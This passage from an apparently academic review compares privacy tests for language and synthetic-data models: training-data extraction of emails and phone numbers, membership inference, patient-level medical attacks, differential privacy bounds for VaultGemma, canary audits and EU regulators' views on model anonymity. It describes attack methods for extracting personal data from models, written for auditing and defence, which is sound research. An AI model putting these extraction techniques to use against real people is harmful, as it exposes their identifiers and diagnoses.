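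The extraction test used 500 documents from the Pile's training data, 300 with an email address and 200 with a telephone number. The model received the text just before the identifier and generated 32 continuations. As a control, the test repeated the query with an unrelated prefix. A document counted as leaked only if the model wrote the exact identifier after the real prefix and not after the unrelated one.

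| Documents probed on the 6.9-billion-parameter model | Number | Leaked |
|---|---|---|
| All | 500 | 83 (16.6%) |
| With an email address | 300 | 64 (21.3%) |
| With a telephone number | 200 | 19 (9.5%) |
| Code, markup or configuration | 95 | 35.8% |
| Prose | 405 | 12.1% |

The leak rate rose with model size, from 5.6% at 410 million parameters to 16.6% at 6.9 billion. Training on a deduplicated version of the Pile made no detectable difference, but the deduplicated models made about one and a half passes over their smaller corpus, which may have cancelled out the benefit. Maricato concludes that auditors should report extraction for each document instead of average membership.

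The contrast is less sharp than it looks, partly because the two results come from different experiments. He ran the membership benchmark on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, and at that size 64 of the 500 documents leaked, not 83. The two experiments also used different documents.

The numbers are also compatible. The 2.8-billion-parameter model leaked 12.8% of documents. If a membership test recognised that share of members with certainty and guessed about all other documents, its AUC would be 0.128 + 0.872 × 0.5 = 0.564. Most researchers would call that AUC weak, even though the model would have exposed about one member in eight.

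The blind baseline's score is also suspicious. On a truly random split, a classifier that never uses the model should score about 0.5, but this one scored 0.646. The benchmark filters out texts that overlap heavily between the two groups, and Meeus and colleagues warned that such filtering can make members and non-members differ. Maricato's comparison correctly shows that a raw AUC on this benchmark proves little, but the comparison is weaker evidence that no membership signal exists.

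His own figures suggest that one does exist for some texts. For 18% of members and 4% of non-members, at least one sample recovered half or more of the real continuation. Nearly all of this difference came from GitHub code, where the figures were 67% and 11%. On Wikipedia, ordinary web pages and preprints, the rates for members and non-members were almost identical. Some of the gap on code may reflect differences between the two groups of files, but a test that flags 67% of members and 11% of non-members is much better than guessing. The membership scores and the identifier test both point to code as the main source of leakage, which averaging over all types of text hid.

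### Does the mismatched prefix rule out guessing?

Suppose a training document reads "Written by Ana Silva, contact:" and then gives ana.silva@gmail.com. A model could write that address by combining the name with the most common email provider. If the tester replaces the prefix with a paragraph about gardening, the model has no name to work from and writes something else. Maricato's criterion would count the document as leaked, even if the model had never seen Ana's address.

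His control removes the cues along with the context that would trigger a memory, so it cannot separate their effects. It does rule out addresses that the model writes whatever the prompt, such as a widely used support address. Removing those cases lowered the rate for email addresses from 26.7% to 21.3%.

Luo and colleagues found that models produce correct addresses for people outside the training data when the prompt contains most of the address. This weakens Maricato's argument that the result is robust because nobody could reproduce a non-member's identifier by chance, although that is true of a random string. The increase with model size doesn't distinguish memorising from guessing either, because larger models are better at both.

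The control also does not show that the leak comes from that particular document. A software maintainer's address may appear in hundreds of files, and the model could have learned it from any of them. This makes little difference to the maintainer, but it matters to an auditor who wants to know which document to delete.

Some of the 83 are probably real leaks. The model reproduced 19 telephone numbers, which are harder to guess than an email address built from a name, though a few of the prompts may have contained a similar number. Subramani and colleagues' tests on a Pythia model of the same size gave a similar rate for email addresses, but they had no non-member baseline either, so the agreement doesn't show whether the addresses were leaked or guessed.

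Maricato could supply the missing control by running the same probe on documents in the Pile's test split, which also contain identifiers. If the model correctly wrote, say, 5% of those identifiers, about 58 of the 83 leaks would remain as evidence of memorisation. He estimates that a probe costs about two cents per document at the prices of leading commercial models, so auditors could afford to add such a control routinely.

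### Using a membership test to check an extraction

An adversary can also combine the two tests. If he asks a model for Ana's telephone number, he gets an answer but doesn't know whether it is right. He might be able to find out from a membership score.

Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, tried this on GPT-Neo, an open 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile. They used 1,000 passages from a public extraction benchmark that each occur only once in the training data. For each passage, they gave the model the first 50 tokens, generated 20 candidate endings and used membership scores to pick one.

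The choice of score hardly mattered. Picking the ending with the highest probability gave the right 50 tokens for 50.8% of passages, and the best membership score raised this to 51.0%. Nearly half of the chosen endings were wrong, even though the benchmark's passages were selected to be fairly easy to extract.

Membership scores were more useful for deciding whether to believe the chosen ending. The best one compares the probability of the ending after the true opening with its probability without the opening. It separated right endings from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.88 to 0.91, depending on how the researchers generated the candidates, while plain probability reached 0.83 to 0.88. On a larger set of 15,000 passages, a blind classifier that used only the words reached 0.64, so most of this success comes from the model.

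At a threshold that accepts 5% of wrong endings, the best score accepts about 41% of right ones. Of 1,000 chosen endings, 508 of them right, it would accept about 208 right and 25 wrong. The share of right endings would rise from 51% among those chosen to 89% among those accepted, but the adversary would discard about three-fifths of the right ones.

These AUCs are much higher than those from ordinary membership tests on pretrained models, mainly because the comparison is easier. The "members" here are passages the model has just reproduced, so it has memorised them strongly, and the "non-members" are its own mistakes.

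Hayes and colleagues looked only at texts with high membership scores and found almost none that the model could reproduce. This left open whether texts that a model can reproduce get high scores. Al Sahili and colleagues tested such texts and found that they usually do. The two findings are consistent if extractable texts are a small, strongly memorised subset of those that a membership test can detect. Some of the agreement is built into the tests, however, because a passage is easy to extract when the model gives its ending a high probability, and most membership scores measure the same probability.

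Al Sahili and colleagues repeated the experiment with identifiers. They fine-tuned two small models on Enron emails, 2,000 of which contained a telephone number, and repeated those emails one to five times.

| Numbers recovered, by times the email occurred | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion parameters) | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

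Many Enron staff shared the same area code and exchange, and a signature may repeat a number from earlier in the email, so an unknown share of the 33.5% single-occurrence rate comes from guessing. The increase with repetition is much better evidence of memorisation, because repeating an email during training doesn't make its number easier to guess. Plain probability separated the right numbers from the wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.91 for both models.

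### Average scores that hide exposed patients

The disagreements so far have been between different types of test, but Moritz Knolle and colleagues, in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (2026), found a similar one within membership disclosure alone. They attacked models trained on seven medical datasets, including images, electrocardiograms and health records. The attacks failed for a large proportion of the data but could link some patients to a model with almost 100% certainty, according to *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), an account by Knolle's employer, the Technical University of Munich.

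These models would have seemed fairly safe if risk had been averaged over all patients. The exposed patients often belonged to groups with few members in the dataset, and more patients were exposed as the models became larger. Ruth Ntumba, in Imperial College London's account of the same study, gives the example of a model that predicts from a routine blood test whether immunotherapy will work. The model was trained on cancer patients, so an attacker who links someone's blood test to its training data learns that the person probably has cancer.

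The attacker needs access to the model, the patient's actual record, and enough similar data and computing power to train their own models. Someone who already has a patient's blood test may also know about the cancer. The finding is still good evidence of how much the models retain about particular people, regardless of who might exploit it.

The work by Knolle and colleagues is weaker evidence about language models because it tested models that make medical predictions. A diagnostic model trained on thousands of patients also has far fewer records to retain than a language model trained on the web. Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought* reports that Knolle now plans to study generative models.

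The researchers recommend differential privacy, but Maricato interprets their results as showing that it can still leave some people exposed, depending on how the developer accounts for it.

*Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) points to a harm that none of the disclosure tests would count. A model's prediction for a record can shift considerably when that record is in its training data, and the study reports that the shift extends to the same patient's later records, including some from after the patient's health had changed. If the clinic's model has memorised Ana's record, it may go on predicting her old condition after she recovers. She could then get a wrong diagnosis because she contributed her data, even though no adversary learns anything.

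### Type of disclosure, averages and baselines

Maricato presents his results as a reason to prefer extraction to membership. But his two tests differ in three respects at once: what they look for, whether they average over documents or count them, and what they compare the result with. Setting the results side by side helps to separate these:

| Study | What the test looked for | How the result was reported | Compared with | Result |
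|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maricato | Membership | Average over all documents | Blind classifier | No significant gain |
| Maricato | Reproduction of ordinary prose | Average by type of text | Non-members | Almost no difference |
| Maricato | Exact identifiers | Count of documents | Unrelated prefix | 83 of 500 |
| Knolle and colleagues | Membership | Average over all patients | Guessing | Mostly looks safe |
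| Knolle and colleagues | Membership | Patient by patient | Guessing | Almost certain for some |
| Wei and colleagues | Membership | By number of copies | Random non-members | AUC from about 0.54 to 1.00 |

The results of both membership and extraction tests can look harmless when averaged over a large group and alarming when reported for particular people or heavily repeated texts. Most of the disagreement Maricato describes therefore comes from how he reported the results, and some of it probably comes from the weaker baseline in his identifier test.

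Hallinan and colleagues describe a difference in aims that can lead extraction and membership studies to disagree about the same model. Extraction studies usually look for the subset of training texts that a model reproduces well, so any success counts. Membership studies try to distinguish all members from all non-members, so a few certain successes among many failures produce a poor score. Salem and colleagues formalize the distinction. The target is a random record in their standard version of the membership game, but the adversary chooses it in a stricter version. Only a model that resists the stricter attack protects unusual people as well as typical ones.

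The type of disclosure still affects what a tester can find. In the Hubble experiments, random assignment gave every test the same non-members, yet the tests differed in ways that averaging does not explain. A loss-based test detected repeated passages before verbatim extraction did. Testers could recover facts from the paraphrased biographies, which had no fixed text to extract. The models also memorised chats without linking the speakers to their descriptions.

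A fair comparison would run every test on the same model and the same people, with randomly chosen non-members, and report how many people each test exposes at the same low false-positive rate. The Hubble models are public, so this comparison could be run on the invented biographies. It is harder for real people, because a strong membership test for one particular person generally needs many reference models, while an extraction probe needs only samples from the finished model. This difference supports Maricato's recommendation better than his AUCs do.

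Reporting results person by person can also produce many false claims about individuals, a problem that averages avoid. Cooper and colleagues note that their test limits the chance of a false claim about each candidate, but not the share of claims that are false across many candidates. Suppose an auditor tests a million people at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and the model has memorised something about 1,000 of them. Even if the test finds all 1,000, it will also wrongly flag about 1,000 others, so about half of the people flagged will be false positives.

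Tonekaboni and colleagues suggest reporting both whether each person's test is positive and which pieces of information trigger that result. They regard a membership result as much more worrying if it needs only a little information about the patient, especially if that information identifies the patient uniquely. Ana's employer would learn almost nothing new from a positive result that requires her entire medical record, but one that requires only her age, postcode and year of diagnosis is a risk the clinic has to deal with.

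## How does the synthetic-data setting differ from training on web-scale corpora?

A patient's clinic record and her forum post could contain the same facts, but they need different leakage tests. The clinic removes her name, keeps one row about her and publishes a synthetic table once. A web-scale corpus may contain her name, several copies of her post and other people's remarks about her, and users can query the model trained on it for years.

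### Names in the training data

Pilgram and colleagues' case for setting identity disclosure aside depends heavily on the assumption that the training data contain no direct identifiers. A synthetic row that matches Ana has no name on it, so her employer first has to decide that the row is about her. The assumption still holds for models trained on de-identified hospital codes, like the one Tonekaboni and colleagues audited.

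A model trained on web text can write the name and the diagnosis in one sentence, so the employer doesn't need to match anything. Part of the panel's argument still holds, because if the employer starts from Ana's name and the model correctly supplies her diagnosis, that is attribute disclosure with the name as the quasi-identifier. An attribute test can measure it.

The argument fails when someone starts with the post and looks for the name. Suppose the employer has an unsigned copy of her post and asks the model who wrote it. If the model answers "Ana Silva" because it trained on a signed copy, this is identity disclosure, since the model has attached a real identity to a record. Neither a membership test on the post nor an attribute test that starts from her name would detect this. Testers of web-trained models therefore also need a reconstruction test like that of Lukas and colleagues,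 in which the tester hides the name and asks the model for it, with posts from outside the training data as a baseline.

Developers could try to restore the panel's assumption by deleting identifiers before training. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) argue in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* that this works only for information in a fixed format. People spell out email addresses in words to avoid spam, and a remark about a friend's custody battle reveals her divorce without mentioning it. An extraction test for identifiers can check how well the filter worked.

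### One person, many documents

Whether Ana was in the clinic's table is a yes-or-no question, and deleting her row removes everything the table contains about her. In a web corpus, the answer depends on the unit of data, which could be her post, any page that quotes the post, everything she has written, or everything anyone has written about her.

In an example from Brown and colleagues, Alice texts Bob about her divorce, and Bob then tells Charlie. If a developer deletes all of Alice's messages, Bob's replies still reveal the divorce. If the developer deletes the whole conversation between Alice and Bob, the one between Bob and Charlie remains, though Alice took no part in it. A document can also expose someone other than its author. In the Enron emails, an employee sent his wife's Social Security number to a colleague to arrange insurance, though she had no connection with the company.

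This weakens the comparisons that the tests rely on. A reference model "without Ana" is easy to define when she has one row. With web text, a tester who leaves out only her forum page might still train on an article that quotes it, and would then conclude that her data had hardly any effect. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, found that a near-duplicate can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy. They also found that near-duplicates are widespread in real training data and that deduplication leaves them in place.

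Clinical notes show the same problem on a smaller scale, because doctors often copy text from one visit's note into the next. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) further trained a 9-billion-parameter language model on 378,035 notes from 26,948 patients, about 14 notes each, that still contained identifying details. They compared the model's output with all of a patient's notes and counted any matching run of 30 tokens. When they prompted the model with a patient's appointment details, 95.9% of its outputs contained such a run, and the matches came from 2.81 different notes on average. Checking one note at a time would have shown only part of what the model revealed about each patient.

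Matching text against everything about a person also produces more matches that reveal nothing. In the same experiment, 36% of the matching tokens were template language, such as standard lists of symptoms the patient doesn't have.

### What differential privacy protects

Differential privacy makes the choice of unit explicit. Its guarantee compares two datasets that differ in one record, so the developer has to decide what a record is.

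VaultGemma (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) is a Google language model with 1 billion parameters, trained with differential privacy from the start. Its training data were 13 trillion tokens of mostly English web pages, code and scientific articles, which Google packed into about 12.7 billion sequences of 1,024 tokens. The privacy guarantee applies to each sequence individually, with ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

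The δ comes from a slightly weaker form of the definition, which Ghasemizade, Dodds and colleagues (2025) set out in *Aim High, Stay Private*:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

δ lets the guarantee fail for rare events, and developers usually choose a tiny value that shrinks as the dataset grows. Ghasemizade and colleagues give 1/n² as an example, where n is the number of people. Applied to 12.7 billion sequences instead of people, that would be about 6 × 10⁻²¹. VaultGemma's δ is much larger, about 1.4/n, so δ alone would permit a procedure that published one or two random sequences in full. Noisy training doesn't fail that way, but a δ this large gives little reassurance.

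If everything about Ana is in one sequence, VaultGemma's guarantee is strong. A test that wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members can correctly flag at most 0.74% of members, because e² is about 7.4. If she appears in two sequences, the definition applies twice. Let D″ be the dataset without either of them:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × (e^ε × Pr[M(D″) ∈ S] + δ) + δ = e^(2ε) × Pr[M(D″) ∈ S] + (1 + e^ε) × δ.

For k sequences, the factor is e^(kε), and the added term grows to δ × (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). With VaultGemma's figures, these are the highest true-positive rates that the guarantee allows for a test of whether the text about Ana was in the data:

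| Sequences about Ana | Total ε | Factor | Limit at a false-positive rate of 0.1% | Limit at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 | 0.74% | 0.0007% |
| 2 | 4 | 55 | 5.5% | 0.005% |
| 3 | 6 | 403 | 40% | 0.04% |
| 4 | 8 | 2,981 | None | 0.3% |
| 7 | 14 | 1.2 million | None | None |
| 13 | 26 | 200 billion | None | None |

At 13 sequences, the accumulated δ term alone is above 1, so the guarantee rules out nothing at any false-positive rate. A single post by Ana could account for enough sequences to reach the larger counts in this table. Google sampled documents from its sources by quality, and at worst one document could enter the training data seven times, though for most sources the number was below three. Sinha and colleagues state that the guarantee counts repeated sequences separately. An average patient in Ronaghi and colleagues' study has about 37,000 tokens of notes,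 which would fill 36 sequences.

These limits are pessimistic because they come from a general rule. A calculation based on the actual training noise might give tighter limits for small groups of sequences. Brown and colleagues also note that the true leakage is often lower than the provable bound. The panel calls for testing in this situation (R9).

Sinha and colleagues ran an extraction test. They gave the model 50 tokens from each of roughly a million training samples and checked whether it wrote the next 50, allowing for small differences. They detected no memorisation, whereas every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy showed some. This is good evidence against copying, but verbatim tests are the least sensitive available, and the model also learned less overall. It answered 11% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, compared with 40% for an ordinary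 Gemma model of the same size.

A model trained with differential privacy can still learn whatever many sequences support, such as the fact that Paris is the capital of France. If thirty pages repeat Ana's diagnosis, the guarantee protects it no more than any other widely repeated fact. Brown and colleagues object that information doesn't become less private because more people know it. Their example is the Panama Papers, leaked financial documents that more than 300 journalists discussed for over a year before publication.

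A developer could choose a larger unit, such as everything one user has written. Brown and colleagues consider this closer to the original intent of differential privacy, but this unit doesn't cover what others write about that user. Ideally the unit would be the secret itself, but the developer would then need to know where each secret begins and ends.

Values of ε for different units are therefore not comparable. Ghasemizade and colleagues recommend ε = 5 for synthetic data from a study of about 600 students who wore sleep-tracking rings. In a table with one row per student, that 5 would cover everything the table contains about a student. VaultGemma's ε of 2 applies to each sequence, so the total exceeds 5 for anyone who appears in three sequences, even though 2 looks like the stronger guarantee. Tables can have the same problem. The students also answered weekly surveys, and if each week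 had its own row, the guarantee would have to cover all of a student's rows together.

### A published table and a model that answers questions

A clinic that publishes a synthetic table can test the exact file that an adversary will see. If its generator has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing Ana's record in each row, a table of 1,000 rows has about a 10% chance of containing it. The clinic can check the file to find out whether it does.

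An attacker with access to the generator itself could draw a million rows and would almost certainly get the target's record, though he would still have to recognise it. With a language model, he can also choose the prompt, which usually matters more than the number of attempts. The tester therefore has to guess what attackers will ask, and a finding of no leakage applies only to the prompts tried.

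Ronaghi and colleagues found that their model's leakage depended on which patient details they put in the prompt. When they used facts that an acquaintance might know, such as age, occupation and number of children, the model recovered sensitive diagnoses no better than chance. They then supplied the patient's name, date of birth, last visit date, doctor and practice location, most of which might appear in an appointment reminder. The AUC rose to 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV, leakage that a test using only the first set of prompts would have missed.

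Some of the extra success could come from guessing, since a doctor's name or a practice's location may hint at a condition. Ronaghi and colleagues therefore built a non-member baseline from patients matched on age, sex and number of notes.

### Populations and sampling fractions

A clinic that knows its table covers 1,000 of a city's 2,000 HIV patients can calculate how well an adversary would do by guessing. Calculating the relative F1 score requires this fraction. For a web corpus, the denominator is unclear, because nobody has a list of all the texts that a developer might have collected.

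VaultGemma's training mixture weighted sources differently, so a document's chance of inclusion depended on where it came from. Even the developer would therefore have no single sampling fraction to put into the formula.

Testers can still use measures that don't depend on the fraction, such as AUC, but these need non-members that allow a fair comparison, which are hard to find after a model's release.

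Attribute tests need fair control people as well as fair control texts, and the web has no patient register from which to draw those people. People who started posting after the training cutoff are a poor match for Ana if she has been online for twenty years. Developers can avoid this problem by planting invented biographies in the training data, as in the Hubble experiments, but only before training.

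### When being in the data is sensitive

Learning that someone is in an HIV registry reveals their diagnosis, but learning that they are in a web corpus reveals almost nothing, because most people who have used the internet are probably in one.

The adversary also needs different information to run the test. Ana's employer needs only a few quasi-identifiers to run it against the clinic's table, and a positive result reveals her diagnosis. To test whether a language model was trained on her post, he needs the post, which already contains whatever he wanted to know. A membership test on web data is more useful to Ana than to her employer, because she might learn from it that a company used her words.

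Brown and colleagues explain why she might object even though the post was public. They draw on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy depends on whether information flows in the way people expected when they shared it. Those expectations cover who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. A change in any of these can turn an acceptable flow into a breach.

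Ana told other patients about her treatment so that they could help one another. A model trained on her post may reveal that information to anyone who asks, including her employer, for any purpose. Brown and colleagues add that some public text was never meant to be public, such as leaked emails or home addresses posted to harass someone. A model can also retain a post after its author deletes it. They conclude that developers should train only on text explicitly intended for public use.

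Disclosing a post from an open forum is arguably less serious if anyone could learn the same things with a search engine. That argument is weaker if the post has been deleted, or if the model connects scattered remarks that no single search would bring together. A tester can check what the model adds by giving one simulated adversary the model and another only a search engine, then comparing what they learn about the same people.

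A membership test gives the same positive result for an encyclopedia article and a post on a support forum, so someone has to judge how private each writer expected the text to be. Brown and colleagues doubted that software could make that judgment, but their evidence came from the tools and chatbots of 2022, and current models would probably do much better. They also argued that the context that matters is often missing from the text, so even a human reader can't always tell, and this argument is less dated.

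### Who can retrain the model

Many of the best tests for tables require rerunning the generator. Ghasemizade and colleagues generated their synthetic data repeatedly, with and without a target student, and compared how close the nearest synthetic row was to that student. The simulated adversary used half of the real data to calibrate the attack. Repeated generation takes little compute for a table of a few hundred people.

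VaultGemma, a very small model by current standards, needed 2,048 specialised chips for one training run. Nobody will retrain a frontier model to measure what one post contributed. Its developer could instead prepare for testing before the single training run by withholding a random set of documents and planting canaries. After training, even the developer can't create random non-members from the same sources.

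The panel's framework assumes that the data custodian runs the tests with its own data and computers. For web-scale models, outsiders run many of the tests, without the training data and often without the model's probabilities. Methods that need only a finished model, such as extraction with matched controls, are therefore more important for these models.

### Models fine-tuned on clinical records

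A hospital that fine-tunes a language model on its own records falls between the two settings. It knows who the patients are and can hold some of them out of training, as it could with tabular data, but the data are text and the result is a model that users can query.

Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned models to diagnose emergency patients, using 10,000 inpatient records from Yale that still contained identifiers. They used only each patient's most recent record, so each record again represented one person. Given the first 500 tokens of a record, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model reproduced a run of at least 30 tokens in 28.2% of cases. The rate before fine-tuning was 7.2%, which shows how predictable clinical records are when the prompt is long. With a 50-token prompt, the rate was 2.3% after fine-tuning and zero before.

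The fine-tuned model also reproduced 3,192 identifiers: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. Li and colleagues checked by hand that each one was in the patient's original record. The model may not have memorised all of them, since an age may follow from the rest of the record and the same doctor may sign hundreds of reports. The model before fine-tuning is a useful baseline for the copied text, but it had not learned the hospital's style. The 3,000 records that Li and colleagues held out for other purposes would be a stricter baseline, because the fine-tuned model has learned that style without being trained on those patients' records.

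Li and colleagues doubt that deleting identifiers would be enough. They reviewed 200 outputs that resembled the original records and found 30 identifiers that their detection software had missed, along with 98 other sensitive details, such as diagnoses and family relationships. The missed identifiers are less worrying than their number suggests, because 23 of them were patients' genders. The 98 other details are stronger evidence and support the panel's emphasis on attribute disclosure, even for text.

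A fine-tuned model also has two training sets, and protecting one does not protect the other. Sinha and colleagues warn that fine-tuning with differential privacy leaves the original web data exposed. Li and colleagues' results on a different medical model are consistent with this. They compared the passages the model reproduced before and after fine-tuning on exam questions, and up to 87% were common to both versions.

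### Synthetic text

A hospital could keep its fine-tuned model private and publish only text the model writes. This is the closest equivalent to a synthetic table, since the adversary gets a fixed dataset and can't query the model. But the text has no columns, so the tester can't simply look for rows that match a target's age and postcode.

In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) measured how much protection this gives. They created 1,000 canaries and added a random half of them, 12 times each, to a dataset of film reviews or news articles. They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on this data and had it write a synthetic dataset of the same size. To infer which canaries had been in the training data, they counted how often each pair of neighbouring words occurred in the synthetic text, then checked whether a canary was more probable under these counts than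 under counts from reference models.

The AUC was between 0.62 and 0.74 with the synthetic text alone, and between 0.91 and 0.999 with access to the model. A canary had to appear 8 to 16 times as often in the training data to be as detectable from the text as from the model. Publishing only the text therefore greatly reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

Runs of eight words from a canary almost never appeared in the synthetic text, whether or not the model had trained on that canary. An extraction test on the published text would have found nothing, but the membership test detected small shifts in which words occur together.

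Random strings are the easiest canaries to detect when the tester can query the model, because it memorises them strongly. They work poorly when the tester has only the model's synthetic text, because a model writing film reviews is unlikely to produce a random string. As the canaries became more random, the performance of the attack on the text fell towards chance. For film reviews, canaries that began like a real review and ended with unusual text worked best, with an AUC of 0.76. An auditor who used only random strings could have wrongly concluded that the published text was safe.

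Meeus and colleagues needed only four reference models because they trained each one on a random half of the 1,000 canaries, so the same four models could be used to test every canary. Reference-model attacks on tabular data often train hundreds of generators for a single target. A hospital could afford four extra fine-tuning runs, but the result would measure leakage of canaries that appear many times, not of a typical patient's record, which appears once.

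The following table sets out which tests are practical in each setting:

| Setting | Unit | Available baseline | Usable test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic table, one row per person | The person | Held-out people, or a generator retrained without the target | Membership and attribute tests |
| Model fine-tuned on one record per patient | The patient | Held-out patients, and the model before fine-tuning | Membership and attribute tests, plus extraction if the records contain names |
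| Model trained on many notes per patient | All of a patient's notes | Matched patients outside the training data | Attribute tests with realistic prompts, plus extraction that ignores template text |
| Synthetic text from a fine-tuned model | One training record | Canaries left out at random, and a few reference models | Membership test with canaries that resemble the real text |
| Web-scale model, tested by its developer | A sequence or document, rarely a person | Documents withheld at random and canaries, both chosen before training | Membership by number of copies, attribute tests on invented people, and extraction |
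| Web-scale model, tested by an outsider | A passage, or a named person | Later texts and people, which match imperfectly | Extraction with matched controls, and attribute tests that start from a name or ask for one |

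## Which of these tests does data protection law call for?

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable person, but not anonymous information. If the clinic's generative model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't stop the clinic from sharing it and gives Ana no rights over it. The legal question is whether someone could identify a person from the model. Evidence of memorisation isn't enough to settle this, because the memorised text may be about invented people, as when a model recites *The Da Vinci Code*.

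The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. Its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026) explain that identifying people means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. This doesn't require a name. If only one person on a street is wearing a black suit and walking a dog, that description identifies them. A sentence about the only dentist in a village can also identify a person, and an extraction test that looks for email addresses would miss it.

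No single test settles the legal question. A valid hit in an identity-focused extraction test can show that a model contains personal data, but finding no hits doesn't show that it contains none. Membership and attribute tests start from a known target, so they don't cover cases such as an employer asking the model who wrote an unsigned post.

### The three criteria from 2014

The Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, proposed three criteria for anonymity in its Opinion 05/2014. Data that met all three could count as anonymous, and data that failed any of them needed a thorough evaluation of the identification risk. Anonymeter's three risk scores correspond to these criteria.

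| Criterion | What must not be possible | Nearest type of disclosure | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singling out | Isolating one person's record | Identity | A synthetic row can be unique without belonging to anyone |
| Linkability | Linking two records about the same person or group | Identity | The linked records may still not show who the person is |
| Inference | Deducing an attribute from other attributes with significant probability | Attribute | A good general prediction also counts |

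Pilgram and colleagues treat singling out and linking as forms of identity disclosure, for which they found no meaningful metric. A clinic that follows their panel's advice therefore directly measures only inference, one of the three criteria. Membership disclosure has no criterion of its own. The inference criterion also lacks a non-member baseline, so a table could fail it merely because years of treatment predict viral load.

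### What an AI model has to show

The Irish regulator asked the EDPB in 2024 whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) answers that such models are not always anonymous, and that regulators have to decide case by case. Some models can never count as anonymous, such as one that a developer has fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice.

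For other models, the likelihood that someone could extract training subjects' personal data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood that someone could obtain such data by querying it, deliberately or by accident. Regulators should consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Both conditions must hold for every person in the training data, so a low average risk, as in the medical models that Knolle and colleagues attacked, is not enough.

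The opinion suggests testing a model against these attacks:

- attribute inference and membership inference
- regurgitation, in which the output directly relates to training data
- reconstruction of training records
- model inversion, which works backwards from a model to features of its training data
- exfiltration of data from the model

The EDPB's list is neither mandatory nor complete, but it includes extraction and both of the tests that the synthetic-data panel favours. The EDPB adds that passing a test is evidence of resistance to that attack only. Desfontaines makes a similar objection to empirical metrics.

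The developer has to document who ran the tests, when, how and with what results. If a regulator cannot confirm from these records that the measures against leakage worked, it may conclude that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. A developer who never ran a membership test therefore can't rely on the lack of evidence of leakage.

The opinion doesn't specify what to compare the results with, so a regulator who saw only the training patients' results from an audit like Stibbe and colleagues' could mistake a general prediction for extracted data. The opinion also mentions that a model can produce inaccurate personal data because it infers statistically, so it covers a harm that the panel's framework leaves out, such as a false diagnosis attached to Ana.

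### Hamburg's objection

Five months before the EDPB's opinion, Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that language models store no personal data. In the paper's example, a model handles the name "Mia Müller" as the fragments "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and its parameters record how likely one fragment is to follow another. The EU's Court of Justice had found personal data in identifiers such as IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers, which point to a particular person or object. The commissioner argued that fragments and their statistical relationships do not. On this view, Ana could demand the deletion of a chatbot's answer about her but would have no claim against the model itself.

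HmbBfDI accepts that models sometimes reproduce training data, but gives three reasons why this proves little. The output may match the training data by coincidence. An attacker needs expertise, money and access to the training data to check the result, which may amount to disproportionate effort. Bypassing a developer's safeguards may also be illegal. Its paper dismisses membership tests in a footnote because they estimate whether a text was used for training and do not show that the model stores it.

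Hamburg is right that a model can produce personal data by coincidence, as Luo and colleagues' results with guessable email addresses show. Its argument that a model holds only fragments is much weaker. A text file also contains only codes for individual characters, and a reader can recover a name from it because the file preserves their order. If a model's parameters preserve enough information to write Ana's telephone number, it makes little difference that no single parameter contains it. Hamburg answers a similar objection about encryption by saying that no key restores all of the training data, but the EDPB's test concerns any one person's data.

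Hamburg's argument that extraction takes too much effort is also weaker now. Subramani and colleagues extracted identifiers by supplying the text that came before them, and Maricato's probes took little effort. Both had the training text to prompt with, but an ordinary user often doesn't, so Hamburg may still be right about someone who appears once on an obscure page.

Its footnote on membership is half right. LiRA can detect training texts that the model would practically never write out, but only because training on them changed the model. A positive result is therefore evidence that the model retained something.

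The EDPB took the opposite view from Hamburg. It says personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even when represented as mathematical objects, and it tells national regulators to take the utmost account of its opinion. Germany's federal commissioner, BfDI (2025), has since said that language models can reproduce personal information verbatim from their training data.

### The French procedure

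CNIL, the French regulator, turned the EDPB's opinion into a procedure for developers, announced in July 2025 (CNIL, 2025) and set out in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026). A developer first looks for signs that the model may have memorised personal data. These signs include names or exact birth dates in the training data, rare records, duplicates, many parameters relative to the amount of data, and training without differential privacy. One sign can be enough to require attack tests, and tests may still be needed when no signs are found. Developers must test language models trained on unfiltered web data.

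One of CNIL's examples concerns membership. A company trains a neural network on households' electricity use to recognise their appliances, and only a few households own a certain appliance. The network's predictions may be much more confident for the households in its training data, which would let an adversary work out which households' data was used.

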